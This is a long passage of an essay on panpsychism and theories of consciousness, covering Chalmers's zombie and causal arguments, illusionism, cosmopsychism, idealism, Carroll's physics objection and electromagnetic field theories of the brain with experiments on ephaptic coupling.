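The two arguments behind Chalmers's way out between physicalism (which he calls materialism) and dualism can be set out in premises. Let P be all the truths of a completed physics, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as "I am conscious". The conceivability argument is:

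1. We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.

Zombies are the usual support for the first premise, because the idea of them, as Maung (2019) explains in *Panpsychism, Conceivability, and Dualism Redux*, involves no logical contradiction. The causal argument points the other way:

1. Experiences affect physical events. For example, a pain makes an arm move.
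2. Every physical event that has a cause has a full causal explanation in physical terms.
3. If so, anything that affects physical events must itself consist in physical facts. Otherwise such events would regularly have two independent and sufficient causes.
4. If experience consists in physical facts, materialism is true.

Chalmers thinks that both arguments are good and seem to conflict only because "physical" has two senses. In the narrow sense, physical facts are the facts about structure and causal roles that physicists describe. In the broad sense, they also include the inner natures of whatever plays those roles, if the intrinsic-nature argument is sound. When people imagine a zombie, they copy a person's structure and don't think about inner natures, because they don't know what those are. The conceivability argument therefore shows at most that experience does not consist in narrowly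 physical facts, and the causal argument shows at most that it consists in broadly physical ones.

Both conclusions are true if experience is the inner nature of matter. A being that copied a person's inner natures as well as their structure would then have experience, so a zombie of that kind would be impossible. Experience would also have effects. If a simple experience plays the role of mass, that experience attracts other masses. A person's experience could have effects through the small experiences that make it up, just as a billiard ball has effects through its particles.

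Both original arguments can be resisted. Some materialists deny that zombies are conceivable, and others deny that conceivable things are always possible. Some dualists accept that experience has no effects, and others expect physicists to find gaps in physical causation that experience fills. Chalmers thinks these replies have real drawbacks, although he says that in some moods he is willing to defend the dualist ones.

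A bigger limitation is that panprotopsychism passes the same test, since both conclusions would still be true if the inner natures were ingredients of experience rather than experiences themselves. Strawson thinks that nothing wholly non-experiential could make up an experience. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that structure alone could not, but no comparable reason to rule out something that is neither structural nor experiential. Chalmers's view seems better supported, because the zombie case is about beings that share our structure and gives us no evidence about unknown inner natures. His argument therefore supports some kind of Russellian monism, and panpsychists need another way to rule out panprotopsychism.

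Panpsychists also face a zombie argument. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff describes a physical duplicate of a human that has no experience as a whole, though all its particles do. This seems about as conceivable as an ordinary zombie. If conceivability is a guide to possibility, the experiences of the particles do not add up to a person's experience, and the version of panpsychism that Chalmers favours is false. Goff suggests that the gap between the particles' experiences and a person's may be smaller than the one physicalists face, since there are experiences on both sides. But a gap remains, and the conceivability argument against physicalism does not depend on its size.

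### Illusionism

These arguments assume that experience is real and is roughly what it seems to be, which illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett deny. On their view, the brain leads us to judge, wrongly, that we have inner qualities that no account of its functions could capture. Scientists then need to explain only why we make that judgement, which is a question about functions. If they are right, Nagel's claim that mental states don't follow from physical facts loses its main support, and the zombie argument no longer threatens physicalism, because a zombie would lack only qualities that we lack too.

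Strawson considers the denial that experience exists the strangest in the history of human thought. He quotes a 1991 passage in which Dennett concedes that there seems to be phenomenology (that is, experience) but denies that there really is any. Strawson answers that anyone who seems to have rich experience does have it, since the seeming is itself an experience. This is convincing if seeming is a kind of feeling, but Dennett takes it to be a kind of judgement, and judgements about experience can be false like any others. Strawson accepts that illusionists and their opponents end up accusing each other of begging the question, and that argument can then go no further.

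Most people find it easier to doubt a premise about emergence or possibility than to doubt that pain feels like something. This is a fair reason to reject illusionism, but it depends on our feeling of certainty, which illusionists claim to explain.

Illusionists would still have to decide which beings to count as conscious. Schwitzgebel suggests that they could keep a more modest notion of consciousness, as whatever natural property is present in clear cases of consciousness and absent in clear cases of its absence. They could then sort beings by whether they have this property, and would have no reason to look for it in electrons.

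### Emergent panpsychism and brute laws

Emergent panpsychists need a law of nature to explain how small experiences give rise to a person's, and *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* gives its general form: when conscious particles have a certain arrangement, a consciousness belonging to the whole system appears. By Strawson's standard this looks like brute emergence, because nothing we know about the particles' experiences makes it intelligible that there should be a further subject. Goff raised doubts of this kind in 2006, in one of the seventeen commentaries on Strawson's paper in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, the volume Stubenberg reviewed.

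The usual reply is that this emergence is less radical, because experience comes from experience. Hedda Hassel Mørch, for example, argues that it is partly intelligible and therefore preferable to completely brute emergence. The reply has some force, since the law would produce a new subject but not a new kind of property. But Strawson argued that brute emergence is impossible. Anyone who accepts even a partly brute law has given up that argument, and can only say that their law is better than the dualist's.

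Goff then asks why we shouldn't instead be dualists and hold that laws link brains directly to experience, with no experience anywhere else. He appeals again to simplicity, since on panpsychism all basic properties are of one kind. A dualist can reply that dualism posits far fewer experiencing subjects.

Emergent panpsychists also have trouble with the causal argument. Chalmers says their view does not escape it, because if the small constituents already account for everything that happens in the brain, the new experience has nothing left to do. Goff, following Mørch, replies that the evidence supports only a weaker claim. Scientists have not found gaps in the physical causes of what brains do, but an emergent experience could itself be a physical state of the brain that the states of its parts do not determine, which would leave no gap. However, for the new experience to make a difference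 of its own, particles in a brain would sometimes have to move in ways that the laws for particles alone do not predict, and Papineau's objection was that there is no sign of such effects.

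## Three ways to attach experience to fields

The claim that consciousness is a field could mean one of three things. Suppose physicists have listed every field that exists and have equations for how each one behaves.

1. On the inner-nature view, the list is complete and the equations are right. The fields on the list have experience as their inner nature, which the equations leave out.
2. On the new-field view, something is missing. Either experience is a further field, or the known fields behave differently where there is experience and the equations need correcting.
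3. On the idealist view, the list covers only appearances. Experience is the basic medium, and physical fields are how it looks to us.

Russell's argument leads to the inner-nature view because it allows for experience without changing any equation. The new-field and idealist views need further support.

### Harris's comparison with spacetime

Annaka Harris's view is hard to place. In *Consciousness Isn't Self-Centered* (Nautilus, 2020), she compares consciousness to spacetime. Matter warps spacetime, and the shape of spacetime determines how matter moves. Harris suggests that consciousness could similarly be a "continuous, pervasive field" that interacts with matter and gives it a further property, and that what is experienced at a place would depend on the matter there. In *The mystery at the heart of consciousness* (Big Think), she also suggests that consciousness could be an all-pervading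 force like gravity. Both suggestions sound like the new-field view. But the 2020 essay also calls consciousness an intrinsic property of matter and proposes the name "intrinsic nature theory", which fits the inner-nature view.

By 2025 Harris was writing like an idealist. In an essay that year, she calls consciousness "Fundamental with a capital F", meaning the one basic reality rather than one basic property among several. She describes the universe as fleeting experiences that take shape in the "space" that is consciousness. She told Carroll on his podcast that she no longer uses the word "panpsychism", partly because it suggests that somebody already has the answer.

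Carroll asked Harris whether she expected any change to the laws of physics. She answered that her view "absolutely leaves the behavior of physical stuff the way we understand it", and added that consciousness might have no effects. Her answer rules out the new-field view and removes half of the comparison with spacetime. Physicists learned that spacetime curves because the curvature bends light and shifts the orbit of Mercury. If matter shapes experience but experience has no effect on matter, the consciousness field is everywhere, as spacetime is, but lacks the physical effects that made spacetime's curvature discoverable. Harris's current position is best read as idealism that leaves physics unchanged.

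### Why fields appeal to panpsychists

A human brain contains roughly 10²⁷ particles. If experience belongs to particles, a panpsychist has to explain how that many separate experiences become one. A field is continuous and extends through the whole brain, so it seems to have no separate parts to combine.

Quantum field theory adds a reason from physics to attach experience to fields rather than particles. *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) collects statements by physicists who agree with Tong that fields are more fundamental than particles. Frank Wilczek wrote in 1999 that the primary elements of reality are fields, not individual particles. The philosopher of physics Michael Redhead called particle states an idealization that nobody observes. The cosmopsychist Freya Mathews extended subjectivity to force fields, and even to space itself, in 2011.

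In *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), the idealist Bernardo Kastrup gives a different argument against starting from particles. He argues that physicists arrive at particles by dividing up what they perceive until they can divide it no further, so particles are like the pixels of an image. A person on a television screen appears as pixels but isn't made of them. He concludes that it is a mistake to infer that experience comes in tiny units because matter does.

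The argument is good, but it works equally well against fields, because physicists also know about fields only through what they observe. If the graininess of matter is no evidence that experience is grainy, the continuity of fields is no evidence that experience is continuous.

### From fields to the universe as a whole

Cosmopsychists go further and attribute experience to the universe as a whole. The modern version relies on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who argued in 2010 that the universe is more basic than its parts. His main evidence is quantum entanglement. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that measurements of their spins along the same direction always give opposite results. A full description of either electron alone gives even odds for each result but leaves out the fact that the results will be opposite, which is a fact about the pair. Since systems become entangled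 when they interact, Schaffer thinks the universe forms one entangled system and that we have good reason to treat it as an irreducible whole.

Another argument for cosmopsychism is that if matter has no smallest parts, micropsychists have no bottom level at which to put the basic experiences, whereas there is always a largest thing. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* (Wager, 2020) includes a "blueprint" that Khai Wager developed with Yujin Nagasawa. Its premises are Schaffer's claim that the universe is the one basic thing and the panpsychist claim that basic things have experience, and its conclusion is that the universe has the basic experience. Itay Shani defended a version of cosmopsychism in 2015, and Philip Goff did so in 2017. In *Consciousness, Spirituality, and Ontological Depth* (2025), Shani describes cosmic consciousness as the ground of all lesser subjects and also a source of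 meaning and value.

The argument from division suits fields well, since any region of a continuous field contains smaller regions. But nobody knows whether fields in nature can be divided forever, because physicists trust their present field theories only down to a certain scale.

Entanglement is better evidence, but its support is limited. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) suggests that people believe the large depends on the small mostly because of everyday cases, such as cloth made of threads, and that this intuition may fail for quantum fields. That weakens the case for starting with the smallest things, but it does not show that we should start with the universe. Nothing about entanglement suggests that an entangled system feels anything, so the experience in cosmopsychism comes entirely from the panpsychist half of the blueprint.

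Kastrup's use of the argument has a further weakness. He follows John von Neumann, who reasoned in the 1930s that interacting inanimate systems form ever larger wholes until a conscious human observes them. Kastrup therefore leaves living observers out of the argument, so it does not support the idea that we are part of the cosmic whole. A cosmopsychist would do better to drop the claim that conscious observation stops the process. Several interpretations of quantum mechanics, including many-worlds, give conscious observers no special role, and on many-worlds a brain becomes entangled like anything else.

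Cosmopsychists also need to explain how one cosmic subject could yield many human ones. Nagasawa himself came to doubt that we could ever do so. According to Closer To Truth's *Panpsychisms*, in 2021 he called the panpsychist approach "a cognitive dead end" because we can't prove it even if it is true.

### Are fields things or bookkeeping?

All of this assumes that fields exist and are not just a convenient way to calculate what particles will do. This was a serious question in classical physics. In the 1940s Feynman and John Wheeler worked out a version of electromagnetism in which charges act on each other directly and there is no independent field. Given an assumption about how the rest of the universe absorbs light, it makes the same predictions as the usual theory. If they were right, a panpsychist who attributed experience to the electromagnetic field would be attributing it to a mere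 method of calculation.

The main reason to think fields are real is that they carry energy. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, and it is natural to think that its energy is somewhere in between during that time. Quantum field theory makes the case much stronger because it treats electrons as ripples in a field too. If particles are themselves ripples in fields, then fields cannot all be just a way of describing particles.

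However, quantum fields may not be fundamental enough for panpsychists to attach experience to. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), explains that the basic item in any quantum theory is the quantum state, a vector in an abstract mathematical space. In a field theory, we can think of this state as built from possible arrangements of fields, and it belongs to the whole system rather than to any one point. Carroll adds that the field description may emerge from something deeper. If so, the experiential inner nature would belong to the quantum state or to that deeper thing, and "experience is in fields" would be imprecise in the same way that "electrons have experience" was.

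### One experience or none in particular

Even if fields are real and experiential, the number of experiences is still an open question. A continuous field has no gaps, but neither does any region of it, such as the part inside your skull or a larger part that also includes the lamp next to you. Continuity therefore supports one cosmic experience no more than it supports infinitely many overlapping ones. It is also unclear whether the 20 or so types of fundamental field would share one cosmic experience or have one each.

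The physics suggests two natural units for experience, points and the whole universe, and neither is the size of a person. Points are a candidate because the equations are local, meaning that a field at one point responds only to what is happening at that point and immediately around it. The universe is a candidate because the quantum state belongs to the whole system. A psychophysical law that picks out brains would have to refer to some further feature of the field.

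The late philosopher John Searle thought this was fatal, because he held that consciousness comes in discrete units and cannot be spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam". Harris accepts that consciousness is spread out in this way. In Nautilus she argues that the content of experience divides while consciousness itself does not, and that the "subject" who has the experience is an illusion. The region that a rock occupies would include experience but no single point of view. There would be no fact about what the rock feels, just as there would be none about what the rock plus five blades of grass feels. Harris and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed what would happen if surgeons wired their brains together. On her view, no subjects would merge, and each person might feel that the content of experience had expanded.

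This removes the need to count subjects, but a similar question about content remains. Before the surgery, Harris's thoughts occur together with her headache and not with Koch's. Something must explain that grouping, and on her view it is the arrangement of matter rather than the field of consciousness.

### Carroll's objection

Carroll argues that physics leaves no room for experience to make a difference. Everything that happens in daily life falls under what Wilczek named the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with gravity where gravity is weak. Experiments have confirmed the theory for energy transfers of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt). Electrochemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electronvolts. For the theory to fail in a brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its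 range by a factor of more than a billion.

A new field of consciousness faces a severe problem. To affect behaviour, it would have to act on the electrons and atomic nuclei in nerve cells, and if it did so strongly enough to matter, particle experiments would already have detected it. Physicists do expect to find more fields, for instance to explain dark matter, but they expect those fields to have escaped notice because they barely affect ordinary matter. A consciousness field that weak could not influence a brain.

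Measured scattering rates are evidence against adding mental states to the known particles. An electron has two spin states, and physicists count both when they calculate how electrons scatter. If each electron could also be "happy" or "sad", there would be twice as many states and the calculated rates would change. The measured rates match the theory without the extra states. Carroll allows that all electrons could be happy, but then their happiness would make no difference to anything.

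The remaining option is that the laws change inside complex systems. Carroll sketches two ways this could work. The masses and charges of particles could depend on the surrounding situation, or a mental quantity could alter the probabilities of quantum outcomes. In standard theory, the probability of outcome *a* is p(a) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is a number that the quantum state assigns to that outcome. The new rule would be p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), where Mₐ is the mental quantity. Anyone who proposes this should explain what M is and how it changes over time, and, if masses vary, where the energy goes.

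Carroll concedes that existing data don't exclude such laws, because collider experiments involve only a few particles at a time. But he sees no physical reason to expect them. An electron responds only to the fields where it is, so it should behave the same way in a rock and in a brain. Particles are also sparse in a brain, with less than one per 100,000 cubes whose side is the electron's Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm, a natural length for an electron).

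The physicists Marina Cortês and Lee Smolin, with Clelia Verde, accept the challenge. They have proposed changing physics so that consciousness plays a part in how the universe develops, and they connect consciousness with unprecedented events. Goff is more cautious in *Putting Consciousness First*, his replies to critics. He says that if whole brains have causal powers of their own, the Core Theory would still be a complete account of particles and fields, and a new neurobiological theory would operate alongside it. He thinks we know too little to rule this out, since one pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

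Goff is right about the brain scans, but his description of the proposal is misleading. He grants that a superintelligence using only the Core Theory would make false predictions about where the particles in his brain will be. If so, the Core Theory is wrong about particles, whether or not we call the correction a separate theory. This version of panpsychism therefore faces Carroll's objection just as a new field does.

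### What the inner-nature view gives up

Carroll objects that panpsychists compare consciousness with charge even though charge has effects and consciousness, on their theory, seems to have none. The inner-nature view avoids this objection. Goff replies that he isn't comparing them, because on his view charge, like mass, is a form of consciousness, and so consciousness does have effects. Carroll also points out that an electron's charge never changes, while conscious states do. Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience never changes.

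Carroll answers that experience then explains nothing about behaviour. *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* imagines two worlds that obey the Core Theory exactly, one purely physical and the other made of consciousness. People in both worlds fall in love and write books against physicalism, and the same equations account for their behaviour. Carroll compares the worlds to a wooden table and an iron table, each holding up a coffee cup. The iron does hold up its cup, but we don't need to mention iron to explain why cups stay on tables.

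In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021), Goff answers that a laptop's hardware runs its software, even though a different machine could run it too. He argues that if consciousness underlies behaviour as hardware underlies software, it has as much of a causal role as anyone could want. Goff seems right that whatever underlies behaviour in this way is a cause, and Carroll seems right that you couldn't discover it by observing the behaviour. Panpsychists can therefore say that experience has effects, but they cannot use those effects as evidence for their theory.

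Carroll argues that people in a purely physical world would also insist that they have experience, through exactly the same causal process, so the insistence can't be evidence of anything non-physical. Goff would say that his evidence is the experience itself, not his report of it. This is the same dispute as the one with illusionists, and physics does not settle it.

Goff acknowledges that panpsychism is an interpretation of physics, not a rival scientific theory. In *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research* (2023), he supposes that scientists find a perfect match between consciousness and maximal integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Materialists would say that the two are identical, panpsychists that conscious particles combine when integrated information is at its maximum, and dualists that a law of nature links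 them. All three views fit the finding, but none predicted it.

Cosmopsychists can respond in the same way. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that the universe could have mental properties, including goals, that explain why it is orderly, without any change to the known laws. But if the laws are the same with or without the goals, no experiment that tests the laws will reveal whether the goals exist.

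### Fields as appearances

Idealists avoid the question of how experience gets into matter because they think only experience exists. *Introducing Idea of World* (Kastrup, 2018) treats a universal consciousness as the only basic thing and everything that exists as a pattern of excitation in it. On this view, the inanimate universe is how that consciousness's thoughts look from outside, somewhat as a brain scan shows how a person's thinking looks from outside. People and other organisms are parts of the universal mind that have become cut off from the rest. Kastrup calls them "alters", a term psychiatrists use for the apparently separate personalities of one patient.

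The word "excitation" comes from quantum field theory, but Kastrup's consciousness is not a field in the physical sense. He describes the universal consciousness as "spatially unbound", according to Closer To Truth's *Kastrup's Analytic Idealism*. In his view, space and the fields in it are part of how that consciousness appears. He also has to explain why a mind's thoughts should follow exact equations. He suggests that they may be instinctual, which would make them regular, but animal instincts are far less exact than the force on a charge.

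Miri Albahari's *Perennial Idealism* (2019) goes further and holds that the basic consciousness belongs to no subject, not even a cosmic one. Albahari writes elsewhere that it lies "beyond the bounds of space and time". On this view, the physical world is a network of subjects that arise together, each a set of dispositions to have certain sensations and thoughts. This is meant to allow a table to exist when everyone has left the room, without a God to watch it.

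Her evidence is partly the testimony of mystics from different traditions and centuries who report a consciousness without subject or object. The scholar Steven Katz denies that such unmediated experience is possible. Even if the reports are sincere and agree, they could agree because all mystics have human brains and many use similar practices. Albahari also raises a deep problem for her view. If the basic consciousness contains no plurality, it is hard to see how it relates to a world with many people in it. Either the world is real and separate, which gives the basic consciousness a boundary it is supposed to lack, or the world does not really exist. Albahari looks for a solution in Advaita Vedānta, an Indian tradition that holds that ultimate reality is one. *Can Consciousness Have Blind Spots?* (2024), which defends the rival cosmopsychism of the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo, objects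 that her solution still tends to eliminate the world.

Kastrup, an idealist, thinks that only living things are separate subjects. On his view, a thundercloud's electromagnetic field is how part of the universal mind appears, and it would not be another experiencing being however intricate it was.

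## Electromagnetic field theories of the conscious brain

Neurons produce electric and magnetic fields when they signal, and since about 2000 several scientists have proposed that a person's experience is this field, or some part of it. Carroll's objection to a new field of consciousness does not apply to most of these theories, because the electromagnetic field is already part of the Core Theory and acts on charged particles, including those in neurons. The theories start from a brain-sized part of the field, though nothing in the equations of physics distinguishes that part from the rest. Their supporters disagree about which features of the field matter, whether experience affects behaviour and whether anything without a brain has experience.

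### From firing to field

When a neuron receives a signal or fires, ions (charged atoms) cross its membrane, which leaves the fluid at one end of the cell slightly more negative than the fluid at the other. Two opposite charges a short distance apart form a dipole, with an electric field around it. Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, lie parallel to one another, so their dipoles point the same way and their fields add up. EEG electrodes on the scalp detect a small part of the combined field.

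The strength of the combined field that neurons produce depends on their timing. If N neurons each contribute a field of strength *a* and their rhythms peak together, the total is N × *a*. If the peaks come at random moments, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about √N × *a*. A thousand synchronised neurons therefore produce about as strong a field as a million unsynchronised ones, so the brain's field mostly reflects the activity of synchronised neurons.

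### McFadden's theory

The best known of these theories is the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory of Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey. It is meant to solve the binding problem, which is how we see a single red ball rolling past when different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and motion. McFadden (2020) argues in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field* that neurons and computers combine information only over time. When a computer searches photographs for one actress, its first logic gates may be working on the next photograph by the time the last gate produces its output, so the computer is never in a physical state that contains all the information at once. By contrast, he argues, a field's value at each point reflects all the charges around it at the same moment.

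On his theory, the path from firing to behaviour has four steps:

1. Groups of neurons fire in step, so their fields reinforce each other.
2. The combined field holds the information from all those neurons in a single physical thing, and this is the conscious experience.
3. The field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons. This makes no difference to most of them, but when a neuron is about to fire, a change of less than a millivolt can tip the balance.
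4. Those neurons drive speech and movement, and the person experiences the field's influence as thinking and willing.

McFadden uses these steps to explain several familiar facts. We can whistle while cycling but cannot read while holding a conversation because, he argues, unconscious tasks run on separate circuits, whereas conscious tasks share one field, where they interfere like ripples from two stones in a pond. On his account, practice makes a skill automatic because the field repeatedly nudges the same neurons until their synapses strengthen and the nudge is no longer needed. A pianist who starts thinking about her fingers plays worse because the field is now disturbing a circuit that works without it.

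McFadden's main evidence is that experience goes with synchronised firing of neurons. In one experiment, monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared from view. In two early visual areas, V1 and V2, the rhythm of the local field, presumably a product of synchronised firing, correlated with whether the monkey saw the dot, but the neurons' firing rate did not. However, Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, cite experiments in which synchrony did not track whether colour and shape were bound together, and point out that neurons also synchronise under anaesthesia and in seizures. McFadden replies that synchrony isn't enough, because the field must also carry information about the world, and the field in a seizure carries almost none. This is reasonable, but it means he has to measure information as well as field strength, and he has criticised rival theories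 for relying on vague thresholds of that kind.

The second step is the weakest. McFadden writes that information from the whole field is available at every point in it, as a phone can receive a television programme anywhere in range of the transmitter. But the field at a point is only six numbers at any moment, and very different arrangements of charges can give the same six. A phone can recover the programme from one place because it follows the field there over time. That is integration in time, which McFadden thinks cannot be enough for consciousness. The field's whole pattern across the brain does contain the information, but spread over many places, as it is in neurons. If McFadden relied on the whole pattern instead, the field's advantage would be smaller than he claims.

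Another difficulty is that a neuron's field has a short range. By McFadden's own estimate, the field of a single firing neuron affects a volume only about 80 micrometres across, which contains at most about 200 neurons. To reach further, the activity has to pass along chains of neurons that fire in step, and these communicate mostly through synapses. So the field may combine information locally, but combining it across the brain depends mostly on neurons.

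To explain why the brain's electromagnetic field should feel like something, McFadden asks us to imagine it from its own point of view, or from that of a photon travelling between two neurons. But relativity gives a photon no point of view, since nothing moving at the speed of light has a frame of reference in which it is at rest. McFadden also appeals to Chalmers's suggestion that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. This is a basic psychophysical law, which McFadden restricts to information in fields.

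### Pockett's patterns

Susan Pockett, a neurophysiologist in New Zealand, published a field theory at about the same time. She holds that conscious experiences are identical with certain spatial patterns in the brain's field. These patterns depend on how regions of positive and negative charge are arranged across the cortex and through its depth. The fluid around a pyramidal cell becomes negative near the part receiving input and positive further along, so inputs at different depths produce different layers of charge. On this view, neurons are important only because they produce the pattern, and the same pattern produced by a machine would be the same experience.

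Pockett and McFadden disagree about the third and fourth steps. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, which compares theories of consciousness, classes Pockett's as epiphenomenalist, meaning that consciousness is a by-product with no effects. On this view, neurons both move the arm and generate the field, but the field does not move the arm. A person's reports would still usually match their experiences, because the same neurons cause both. But Carroll's point about reports applies here too, since the reports would be the same if the field felt like nothing.

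Epiphenomenalism is also hard to reconcile with Pockett's claim that experiences are identical with field patterns. If the brain's fields influence neurons, and some of those fields are experiences, then experiences influence neurons. She therefore needs the patterns that are experiences to have a negligible influence on neurons, which experiments can test.

### Resonance, brain operations and the vacuum

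Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler at the University of California, Santa Barbara, start from panpsychism. On their general resonance theory, all matter has at least rudimentary experience, and things that vibrate at the same frequency can merge their experiences. Neurons with matching rhythms exchange energy and information faster than other neurons, and when enough of a brain resonates together, its many small experiences become one larger one. The shared resonance also marks the boundary of a subject. Jones and Hunt stress that this resonance is in electromagnetic fields throughout the brain and body, and that synchronised firing is only part of it. They hope this avoids the problem of cases where synchrony or binding occurs without the other.

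Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts developed their theory, operational architectonics, by studying EEG recordings. The signal at each electrode stays statistically steady for a fraction of a second and then changes abruptly. They take each steady stretch to be a single operation by a local group of neurons, which corresponds to a simple feature of experience, such as a colour. When the stretches at several electrodes start and end together, the operations have joined into a larger unit, which corresponds to something like a whole object. Larger units can join in turn, so experience and the field have the same nested structure. This makes the theory easy to apply to recordings, but it is a claim about which structures match, so a dualist, a physicalist or a panpsychist could accept all of it.

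Joachim Keppler's theory concerns the zero-point field, which is the electromagnetic field in its lowest energy state. In quantum theory, each mode of the field (a vibration with its own frequency, ν) keeps an energy of ½hν, where h is Planck's constant, even in a vacuum at absolute zero. Keppler, who has written on this with the cosmopsychist Itay Shani, thinks that the zero-point field contains the whole range of possible experiences. In his theory, a brain selects an experience from this range, rather than creating it, by resonating with some of the field's modes and amplifying them.

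The zero-point field is the same in a waking brain, a sleeping brain and a brick, so in Keppler's theory any difference in consciousness between them must come from how the brain resonates with the field. The evidence for this resonance is weak. Jones and Hunt ask why quantum theories of binding need the quantum level if synchronised neurons already do part of the binding, and the same question applies to Keppler's theory.

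### Which of them are panpsychist

Hunt and Schooler are micropsychists, and Keppler and Shani are cosmopsychists. Pockett and the Fingelkurts brothers are not panpsychists, because they attribute experience only to certain patterns or structures, which so far as anyone knows occur only in brains.

It is disputed whether McFadden's theory is panpsychist. Asked why a toaster's field is not conscious, he replies that conscious things are made of fields although most fields aren't conscious, just as living things are made of matter although most matter isn't alive. In his view, a conscious field must be complex enough to encode complicated computations and able to transfer thoughts to another conscious being. According to *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, however, McFadden's theory "seems to entail a form of panpsychism", since he treats information as conscious at every level. On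 this reading, particles have isolated scraps of experience, which become unified when the particles contribute to a field.

His own conditions don't settle the matter. The second defines a conscious field in terms of a conscious being. Elsewhere he says that only fields with access to a motor system are candidates for a *scientific* notion of consciousness. That sounds like a limit on what scientists can study, which would still allow a toaster to have an experience that nobody could detect. The motor requirement would also exclude a completely paralysed patient who is wide awake.

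McFadden also applies the theory to computers, predicting that no computer that works only "through matter" will ever be conscious, however fast it is, but that one designed to compute with fields might be. He describes a possible forerunner, a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex evolved by artificial selection to tell two musical tones apart. Some parts of the chip had no wires connecting them to the input or output, yet the chip worked less well without them, apparently because they affected the rest through their fields. But the line between the two kinds of computer is hard to draw, because conventional computers already depend on electric fields to switch their transistors on and off at every step.

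### Whether the brain's fields affect neurons

Ephaptic coupling occurs when the brain's electric fields influence neurons directly, rather than through synapses. McFadden's theory requires this influence to be strong enough to matter in a normal, waking brain.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the synapses with drugs and placed up to 12 fine electrodes in and around individual neurons. One electrode produced an oscillating field of 0.7 to 6 millivolts per millimetre; the brain's natural fields are usually below 5. The field changed the voltage across the neurons' membranes by less than half a millivolt, which is too little to make a resting neuron fire.

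The researchers then injected a steady current that made the neurons fire anyway, usually two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the spikes (the electrical pulses a neuron sends when it fires) but not their number. The researchers scored this timing from 0, if spikes came at random points in the field's cycle, to 1, if they all came at the same point. For a field oscillating once a second, the score rose from about 0.05 at the weakest field strength to 0.15 at the strongest. When the researchers recorded from four neighbouring neurons at once, a field at this frequency shifted the spikes of all four towards the same part of the cycle.

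So the effect is real but modest, and it depends heavily on frequency. At one cycle a second, even the weakest field had a statistically clear effect. At 30 cycles a second, an effect required a field of 5.6 millivolts per millimetre, slightly more than the brain usually produces. This is a difficulty for McFadden's theory, because many of the studies that link consciousness to synchrony concern the gamma range, from about 30 to 80 cycles a second. Later evidence is more favourable to his theory. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes a 2024 study of rodent and human cortex in which pyramidal cells followed both slow and fast fields, while two types of inhibitory neuron followed mainly fast ones.

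Dominique Durand's group at Case Western Reserve University found a more dramatic effect in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues, 2019) reports that waves of activity like those of deep sleep, with less than one cycle a second, travelled through the slices at about 0.1 metres a second. The waves kept travelling at the same speed when the researchers blocked the chemical synapses and the gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

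The team then cut the slices in two. Palomar College's *Neuroscientists Say They’ve Found an Entirely New Form of Neural Communication* reports that they separated the pieces completely, then put them back together with a gap visible under a microscope. In *Neural WiFi*, Durand writes that the waves still crossed, but only if the gap was no wider than about 400 micrometres, and that he had been trying without success to design experiments to disprove the idea. He proposes that active neurons on one side of the gap produce a field strong enough to set off their neighbours on the other side, which then produce a field of their own.

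To test this, his group built a circuit that measured the field in the tissue and generated an opposite field to cancel it. The waves stopped where the circuit was working. This is better evidence than the cut alone, because they changed the field directly. The team has since reported similar effects in living animals, including for seizures and theta waves (Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues, 2022, *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling*). *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports that faster waves, of up to 50 cycles a second, can also cross a cut, although the experiments found this in only six slices and for oscillations too weak to make neurons fire.

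Evidence from waking animals doing a task is scarcer. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember one of six positions for 750 milliseconds and then look towards it. Each monkey had 32 electrodes in each of two areas that help control eye movements. The researchers first compared models of the activity with and without ephaptic coupling. The model with coupling fitted better for four of the six positions in one area but only two in the other. They attribute the failures to the model's trouble with large fluctuations.

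Pinotsis and Miller then asked whether the field predicts neural activity better than activity predicts the field. They used a version of Granger causality, which tests whether knowing one quantity improves predictions of another. The method usually compares earlier times with later ones, but they compared neighbouring places at the same moment because fields act almost instantly. In one example, the strength was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. They conclude that the field guides the neurons as a conductor guides an orchestra.

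Pinotsis and Miller's results do not support so strong a conclusion, because they did not measure the field separately. They calculated it from a model of the neural activity, using equations in which the field at one place is the sum of contributions from surrounding neurons, including those whose activity they were trying to predict. A field calculated this way should help to predict the neighbouring activity even if it has no influence on it. The study is therefore compatible with ephaptic coupling, but it is weak evidence about which way the influence runs.

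Overall, fields do affect neurons, at least in tissue. Nobody has yet shown how much difference this makes to an awake person.

### Gold foil and mica

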